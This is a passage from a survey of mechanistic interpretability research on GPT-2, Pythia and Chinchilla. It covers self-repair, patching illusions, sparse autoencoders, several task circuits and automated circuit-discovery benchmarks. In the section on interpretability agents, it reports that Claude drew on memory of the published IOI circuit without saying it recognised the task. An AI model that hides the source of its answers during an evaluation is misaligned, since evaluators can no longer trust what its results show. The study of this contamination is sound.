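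Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair that Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the name movers. Removing them weakens the prediction of "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that these two heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' contributions to the logit difference after the removal.

Backup name movers attend less to a name when a name mover has already copied it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to "Mary" again and copy it. It is unclear what signal they respond to. Removing the most obvious candidate, the part of a name mover's output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", made little difference to most backup heads.

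These findings don't explain why a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout during training was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond to the change.

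The total effect of removing a layer should be at least as large as its direct effect, since the removal also takes away information that later layers might use. On most prompts and in most layers, it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

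This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, though McGrath and colleagues go further and say it disproves the guess that dropout causes self-repair. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout might still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small, but there is now little reason to think it was the cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, and so favours networks that still work when this happens.

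Removing a whole layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead replaced the outputs of single heads and measured the effects on ordinary text, in several model families including GPT-2. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and replacing the head's output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the rest of the model might compensate for almost none of the head's contribution on one token and for more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

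Part of the compensation involves no other head or neuron. Before GPT-2 small computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, a step called layer normalisation. A head that supports the right answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that is left. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and the head's direct effect changes by ΔDE,

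change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation typically accounts for around 30%, but they describe this sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair, and they treat the figure as rough. Rescaling probably matters much less for IOI, since 2% of a logit difference of 3.56 is only 0.07.

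Individual MLP neurons account for another part of self-repair. If an early head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, then removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. Copy suppression works on the same principle. A few neurons often produced much of this effect on a given prompt, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest.

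Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether backup name movers are a separate kind of head. On general text, they found cases where these heads copy names even when nothing has been removed from the model. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names on IOI sentences too. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, and the first to do so also leaves a signal that the name has been copied. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the layers build up an answer, rather than a special provision against damage. They call this view the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative. It doesn't fit every class of head in the circuit, since previous token and induction heads seem to have no such replacements.

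The 2022 division into name movers and backups is therefore better read as a difference in how the heads behave on intact IOI sentences. This doesn't change the algorithm, because heads in both groups copy the name that remains.

### What removing a component measures

Self-repair makes removal an unreliable measure of a head's importance, because removing a head that contributed most of the result can have as little effect as removing one that contributed nothing. Philosophers face the same problem with causes that have a backup. For example, a shot can cause a death even if a second gunman would otherwise have fired. McGrath and colleagues suggest borrowing from theories of causation designed for such cases.

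Removing single components can also mislead in the other direction. A head that suppresses a wrong answer on ordinary text looks harmful on a task where that answer is right. Removing a component can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce, so some of the resulting behaviour is an artefact of the experiment. Layer normalisation is the clearest example.

Rushing and Nanda thought that circuit research could still work despite this compensation, because it only has to identify which components matter. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation rarely changes which ones stand out. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, and on a narrow task the compensation can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting outputs to zero, and suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed or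 patching particular paths. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, so that identification is fairly reliable. Their completeness and minimality tests are less reliable, because they let the remaining heads respond.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Heads are fairly coarse units. The S-inhibition heads send both a name and a position, for instance, and patching a whole head moves everything it writes. A finer method is to patch a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of a component's activations. If v is a direction of length 1, and a_A and a_B are the component's activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

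a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

Patching a direction v changes only the component of the activation along v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used this kind of patching to look for the position signal, since whether the subject comes first or second is a binary fact that one direction could encode. They found v with distributed alignment search, which adjusts v until patching it makes the model respond as if the two names had swapped places.

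They searched at two points between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, both at the final token. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which any signal from the first group to the second must pass through. The other was the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute almost nothing. They found a direction with a sizeable effect at each point. In the results below, a fall of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

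| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer: only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer: all hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
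| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increases it. Makelov and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction with a network that has three hidden units. The first unit copies the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, although its output weight is 2. The third also copies x and has an output weight of 1. The output is therefore 2·h₂ + h₃ = x, which comes entirely from the third unit.

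Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along an equal mixture of the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what an input of 5 would give, even though the third unit, which carries the signal, has not changed. The patch uses the difference in the first unit between the two inputs to switch on the second unit, which never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway, and they call the impression that the patched direction carries the signal an interpretability illusion.

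An MLP layer has many directions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, the layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. If a method finds a position signal in random weights, finding one in the trained weights is very weak evidence about what the model learned.

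Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that even a good direction can have a large part that later computation ignores, so the presence of such a part is not evidence of a problem. In the three-unit network, they patched only the part of the third unit that can affect the output. Everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal, yet the output moved from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would reject the correct unit.

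That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, it gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 under the same treatment, so such a small network can't show whether the test works. Their general point that a large ignored part is a reason for suspicion but not proof is still fair. The random weights and the effect of patching the whole layer are better evidence that something is wrong with the MLP direction.

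Wu and colleagues also argued that the search had found nothing in the MLP layer, because the patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases. They noted that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer, especially when the model is nearly undecided. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that supplies half of the required change matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The two sides disagree here about how to score a patch, but they agree that the MLP layer doesn't carry the position signal.

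They also agree about the residual stream, where the results support the 2022 account. The direction that the search found is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-inhibition heads write to it. Two kinds of evidence therefore support this location for the position signal. These experiments don't settle what the signal encodes, because in "Mary and John" the first name is also the one before "and".

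Wu and colleagues found that the writing of the signal is more spread out across heads than the 2022 account suggests. The attention heads of layer 8 together could change the answer in up to about half of cases, but no single head could change it alone. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 mattered most, as Wang and colleagues had said, but together they changed the answer in less than 20% of cases. Copying in layer 9 looked similar. Head 9.9 was the most important but could not produce the right name alone. A head that scores zero may still contribute, since it can shift the logit difference without changing the answer. The roles described in 2022 still hold, but the boundary of the circuit is less clear than a list of 26 heads implies.

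### Names and positions as features

If the circuit works with names and positions, each head's output should split into parts that stand for them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested this with a simple sum:

activation ≈ average + u(IO) + u(S) + u(position)

To get the vector for "Mary" as IO, they averaged a head's activations over all prompts with that IO and subtracted the overall average. They could then edit a prompt's activations, for example by subtracting the vector for "Mary" and adding the one for "Alice". Across the groups of heads in the circuit, more than 80% of the edited model's predictions matched those of a model given real activations from a prompt with the new value. The interactions between heads also split into a few strong terms, mostly those the 2022 account predicts. This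 study supports the algorithm more directly than any other later study of the model, because it shows that researchers can change the algorithm's variables one at a time.

It also adds that the query of name mover 10.0 contains the IO name as well as the subject's name and position. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 have probably already copied the IO name to the final token. If so, the name movers don't all start from the same information.

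The researchers knew which variables to look for, though, and on most tasks nobody does. The usual tool then is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Makelov and colleagues trained some on IOI sentences and others on general web text. Both kinds learned interpretable features that agreed with the roles Wang and colleagues had given the heads, but they were much worse for controlling the model. With the autoencoders trained on IOI, editing a handful of features could change the position but had only slight success with the IO name. Those trained on web text often required edits to 32 or more features for a noticeable effect, and did about as poorly as autoencoders with random features.

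Two faults in the autoencoders help explain this. In the query of head 10.0, they reliably learned features for IO names but very few for subjects' names, apparently because the subject's name is represented slightly more weakly there. Removing either name from the query changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so someone relying only on these features might have wrongly concluded that the head ignores the subject's name. The autoencoders also tended to split a two-valued property, such as position, into many features with no clear meaning. The researchers didn't tune their autoencoders thoroughly, so better training might reduce both faults.

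A feature can also look like the cause of an error without being one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and looked for features that were more active when it failed. The clearest was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed 93.3% of those, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Switching the feature off didn't help (accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%), which is evidence against the natural explanation that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the circuit. The feature was also the top one in only one of five repetitions with newly generated prompts, although the effect of the word itself persisted in all five. That effect doesn't count directly against the 2022 algorithm, because the paper scored any first word other than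 IO as a failure, so the model could fail a prompt while still preferring "Mary" to "John".

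## More tasks in small models and automatic search, from 2023

The IOI circuit supports a general claim about language models only if the circuits behind other behaviours are about as orderly. In 2023 researchers began to check this on other tasks in small models, at first by hand and soon with software that automated part of the search.

### Greater-Than: years in a century

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a sensible ending. The task, usually called Greater-Than, has dozens of right answers instead of IOI's one, so the researchers subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. Across 10,000 sentences about subjects such as wars, dynasties and pilgrimages, the difference averaged 81.7%.

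They traced the answer backwards by path patching, as in the IOI study. Their replacement sentences had a start year ending in 01, for which nearly every ending is valid. A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 then does so for years above 01, which moves probability onto years that are too early. The largest direct contributions to the output came from MLP layers 8 to 11, the part of the model that the IOI account left unexplained. Only one attention head also made a notable direct contribution. They then patched into the MLP layers and found several more heads, in layers 5 to 8.

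At the final token, these heads attend to the "32" and copy it forward. The MLP layers then do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above 32, while layer 11 raises roughly the first fifty of them, which favours end years that give the war a plausible length. Layer 8 affects the output mostly through the later layers. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, and patching its routes through the other MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

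Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by feeding the real sentences through the routes they had identified and the 01 sentences through the rest of the model. The measure was 72.7%, almost nine tenths of its original value. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model now gave impossible years more probability than possible ones.

Within an MLP layer, the comparison is spread across several neurons. Each neuron always adds the same vector, scaled up or down, so it favours the same end years whatever the start year. A single neuron therefore can't compare the two years, because the cutoff has to move with the start year. Patching most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 made almost no difference. The ten most important neurons, added together, produced a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more neurons sharpened it.

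Greater-Than meets the four requirements less fully than IOI. The circuit has few components, but four of them are whole MLP layers. The roles of the heads and layers can each be described in a sentence, and the interventions confirm where the comparison happens but not how. Hanna and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of the start years lie in numerical order, which looks like an obvious basis for comparing them, but removing the dimensions that showed this order changed little. Even after erasing all the start-year information that a linear method could read from the heads' output, the measure was still 64.7%. The heads and MLP layers act in ordered steps, but the comparison itself is a sum of many overlapping patterns, much like the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B.

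The circuit carried over to other wordings. With everything else patched, it kept 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences where something "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges for luxury goods. On a rising list of years it kept 67.8%, or 90.3% once the researchers added one more MLP layer and two heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted a year after 1732. The circuit would have helped with "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model used other components and repeated "32". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability, and acknowledge that it could be a lookup table of which years follow which.

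### Docstrings and successor heads

A docstring is the text in a Python function that describes its arguments. If a function takes the arguments state, size, shape and option, in that order, and its docstring has already described the first two, the next name should be "shape". *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how a four-layer transformer without MLP layers gets this right. It found heads that build on one another's results at three successive levels, so the order of steps is clearer than in Greater-Than. One head works out positions from the fact that a head can attend only to earlier tokens. Another is harder to name because it acts roughly as a previous token head in one part of the prompt and as an induction head in another. The circuit is small and its steps are clearly ordered, but it recovered at most half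 of the model's performance. It therefore clearly falls short as a full account of the behaviour, even in a model simpler than GPT-2 small.

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that take a token with a natural place in a sequence and make the next one more likely, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and a number leads to the number after it. Across models of different designs and sizes, these heads rely on a common set of features that track a number's remainder when divided by 10. Most circuit studies at the time had not shown that the same describable part recurs in many models and helps them predict ordinary training text. But a successor head is a single part rather than a circuit, and it performs only one step, while an algorithm needs several. The heads also do other jobs, so the name "successor", like "negative name mover", describes only one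 of a head's uses.

### Two tasks that share their heads

If every behaviour had its own circuit, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for shared parts by comparing IOI with a task about coloured objects. A prompt might give one solved example, then list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did this too poorly to study, so they used GPT-2 medium and first repeated the IOI analysis there. They found all the classes of heads from the 2022 circuit, but the negative head behaved differently. It attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit, which helps the model answer correctly, and path patching ranked it as the most important direct contributor.

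The two tasks begin and end similarly. Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated word ("pencil" in the example), and mover heads copy the answer. In between, IOI relies on inhibition heads, which steer the movers' attention away from the wrong word, while the colour task relies on three heads that steer it towards the right one. Merullo and colleagues call these three heads content gatherers, a term from an earlier study of multiple-choice questions. When they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers changed nothing.

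Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) mattered for both. Of the other seven, the three inhibition heads and the negative head mattered only for IOI, and the three content gatherers mattered only for the other task.

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so the mover heads got no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

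The rise in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because they have little direct effect on the output, yet redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads, which nobody had altered, then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right one. The IOI account predicts this, so part of that circuit seems to work as a unit on inputs that have nothing to do with names.

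These results partly support the idea of a catalogue of reusable parts, which would make each new behaviour easier to explain. Merullo and colleagues had picked the colour task because its solution looked like that of IOI. In the same model, Greater-Than shared only 3 of its 18 components with IOI. Naming the capital of a country shared 4 of 16, all of them mover heads, so the final copying step seems to recur more widely than the rest of the IOI circuit.

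In larger models, the overlap varied. IOI and the colour task shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, although half of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on both tasks. A catalogue would therefore have to list roles, and researchers would still have to find the heads that fill them in each model, perhaps for each task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this literature that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

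### Automatic search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), the researchers divide the work into three stages. Someone chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers. Finally they patch until only the necessary connections remain. The algorithm they introduced, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), takes over the third stage:

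1. Start with the whole model as a graph, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the second reads the first one's output.
2. Go to the output and take its incoming connections one at a time. Replace what travels along the connection with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from those of the full model. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
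4. Repeat for the next component back, until the search reaches the input.

The distance is the KL divergence D, so if G is the full model and H is what remains of it, ACDC deletes a connection when

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

In an example with invented numbers, a model has only an early head A and a late head B. It has six connections, and τ is 0.10.

| Connection tested | D before | D after | Increase | Decision |
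|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Delete |
| Input → output | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Delete |
| A → B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Input → B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Delete |
| Input → A | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Keep |

The chain input → A → B → output remains. Its final distance, 0.12, is above the threshold because τ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total increase. The order of testing can also matter. If two heads form an OR gate, the circuit keeps only the one that ACDC tests last.

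On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered every type of component in the manual circuit. On IOI, one run returned only heads that belong to the 2022 circuit. But the search tended to miss the negative name movers, because deleting a head that works against the right answer improves the logit difference. Using KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also scored how well ACDC separates the connections of the manual IOI circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

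ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one nudges some quantity inside the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of a connection from component u to component v as

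score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u and x′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is the measure, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂x_v is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v. The first factor is how much patching would change that input, and the second is how sensitive L is to such a change. One backward pass gives the gradients for every connection.

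The estimate fails where the response is not a straight line. Suppose L rises by the same amount as a head's output until the output reaches 1, then stays flat, and the output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower L by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the score is also 0. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the difference in output, 2, gives the correct answer of 1.

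A third approach learns the circuit through training. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar, Wettig, Friedman and Chen, 2024) gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of clean and corrupted signal passing through it. Training adjusts all these numbers together, with the model's own weights fixed, so that the predictions stay close to the original while as many connections as possible carry only the corrupted signal. Rounding the numbers to 0 or 1 gives the circuit. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses noise instead of a corrupted prompt. It replaces a head's output h with λh + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is random noise and λ is the learned number, so researchers don't have to design corrupted prompts for each task. Bian and colleagues also object to patching components one at a time because, they argue, a circuit works as a whole.

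### Comparing the methods

For some years, each new method came with its own tests. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) proposed a common standard, *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), which covers four tasks and five models. They found that attribution methods and learned masks located circuits best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public contest on the same benchmark.

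The benchmark scores a ranking of connections. The evaluators build nine circuits from each ranking, containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model, and replace everything outside each circuit with values from another prompt. They calculate how much of the model's logit difference each circuit restores, where 1 is the full model and 0 is no circuit. The score below is the average distance from 1 across the nine sizes, so lower is better. The test prompts for IOI contain names and objects that the contestants had not seen.

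| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, unstable connections removed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |

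The last two rows are contest entries. Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. Mondorf and colleagues, in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averaged three kinds of attribution patching with Edge Pruning, which they started from the attribution scores to save time. Both entries did well, but earlier methods had left almost no room for improvement on IOI in GPT-2 small. Results there are also a poor guide to results on other models and tasks. Nikankin and colleagues' entry did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple choice in Llama-3.1. Another entry, which scored whole paths through the model, reached 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but a much worse 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

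A set of connections can score well by reproducing the behaviour without being the set a human analyst would have picked. Seth and colleagues checked both on IOI in GPT-2 small. They ran six algorithms and counted how many of 15 known IOI heads appeared among the 15 components that each algorithm ranked highest. They also used two faithfulness scores, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. One is measured with everything outside the circuit replaced by its activity on a corrupted prompt, and the other with everything outside the circuit set to zero.

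| Algorithm | Faithfulness, corrupted | Faithfulness, zeroed | Known heads in top 15 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| With integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| With an adaptive path of integration | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

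Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model. Its circuit was among the most faithful, yet its top 15 components included none of the known heads. Twelve of the 15 were the model's 12 MLP layers, which the 2022 list could not include because Wang and colleagues left them all running. The faithfulness scores also apply to each algorithm's whole circuit, which is larger than its top 15 and may contain known heads further down the ranking. Even so, anyone who had run only this algorithm would have started from very different parts of the model. ACDC did poorly partly because the test required a fixed number of components, while ACDC selects a variable number of connections. Results can also change with the data and settings used for the search, a problem that later studies examined.

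### Naming the parts

None of these algorithms explains what the parts of a circuit do. ACDC's output for IOI is a list of connections between numbered heads, and it doesn't show that head 9.9 copies names. Of the four requirements, automatic search helps with size and with part of the causal evidence, but people still have to work out the roles separately.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried to automate this stage as well. Their AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, was given the components of six published circuits, including those for IOI, Greater-Than and coloured objects. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, wrote test prompts, inspected attention patterns and patching results, and revised the hypotheses. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components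 by function, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the descriptions to the published ones.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the human ones. But a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well. Letting the agent design its own experiments therefore brought no clear gain on this measure, though the measure doesn't reflect whether a hypothesis was tested properly.

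Some disagreements arguably arose because the published labels were wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, another small model, a previous token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Memory is a more serious problem for this kind of test. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, Claude listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. Its name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads match the 2022 paper exactly, but it added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's vocabulary, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the problem.

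To test whether the systems were answering from memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for IOI. A system that relied only on memory would do equally well with any amount of scrambling. Accuracy hardly changed until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so memory can't explain the whole performance. Up to 70%, Claude may have drawn on memory or may have recovered the pattern despite the noise. On other tasks, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone, which is easier when the published circuits are few and similar.

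Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the matrices that control where a head attends and, separately, those that control what it copies, and measured how much the predictions changed. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads within a group are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. The human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's averaged 0.03. For coloured objects, the human grouping scored only 0.02. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that "name mover" correctly describes what they do.

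## Larger models and less tidy tasks, from 2023

Most of the circuits described so far come from small models and from tasks whose rule can be stated in a sentence. Such explanations might not extend to larger models, because these have more components and many of them may share each job. They also might not extend to other tasks, because some may have no short rule, and then there might be no small algorithm to find in a model of any size. Researchers can isolate the effect of size by keeping the task simple and enlarging the model, as some did with IOI in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In 2023, Google DeepMind studied a model with 70 billion parameters.

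### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The model has to work out which of four answers, labelled A to D, is right and then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues analysed only the second step and left knowledge retrieval to future work, so the part they studied is about as tidy as IOI.

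Smaller Chinchilla models can't do even this part. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The 70-billion version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. It was also the only one of three sizes to beat chance on artificial questions that asked only which option matched a given word fragment.

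Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the logit of the correct letter, minus its average effect on all four letters. This subtraction serves the same purpose as the logit difference for IOI. Across 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered most of the model's performance on that other prompt. These 45 are less than 1% of the model's components, compared with 18% of the heads for IOI in GPT-2 small, but they are only the output end of the circuit.

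The heads fell into four rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and copy it. A second group attends about equally to all four labels, and a third attends mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is. The remaining heads, late in the network, seem to amplify the output of earlier components. Most of the 13 MLP layers also favour one or two particular letters, so only some of the 45 components follow anything like a general rule.

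The correct letter heads work much like the name movers in the IOI circuit. Each label comes before its answer, so the model can't have stored at the label whether that answer is right. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that head 18 in layer 24 attends to the text of the right answer and passes information to the correct letter heads' queries. They called such heads content gatherers, a name Merullo and colleagues later borrowed.

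Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the queries and keys contain. They found that three dimensions were enough to reproduce the heads' attention to the labels without loss. That is less surprising than it sounds, because four points never need more than three dimensions once their average has been subtracted. Their guess was that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", which would make the heads useful for any set of labels. They tested this by changing the prompts:

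| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers | No notable difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No notable difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Model did the task badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

The dimensions therefore partly encode position in a list and partly encode the specific letters A to D. The researchers also described the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. They thought the details missing from the pseudocode would matter for predicting how the heads handle unusual labels such as 1, 2, C, D.

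Some measurements were also hard to reconcile. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Their methods worked at 70 billion parameters without much change, but their description of what the components do was less accurate than the one for IOI, even on a simple part of the task.

### Starting from an algorithm

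Lieberum and colleagues began with components and tried to describe them. Researchers can also start by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task, then search the model's activations for the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

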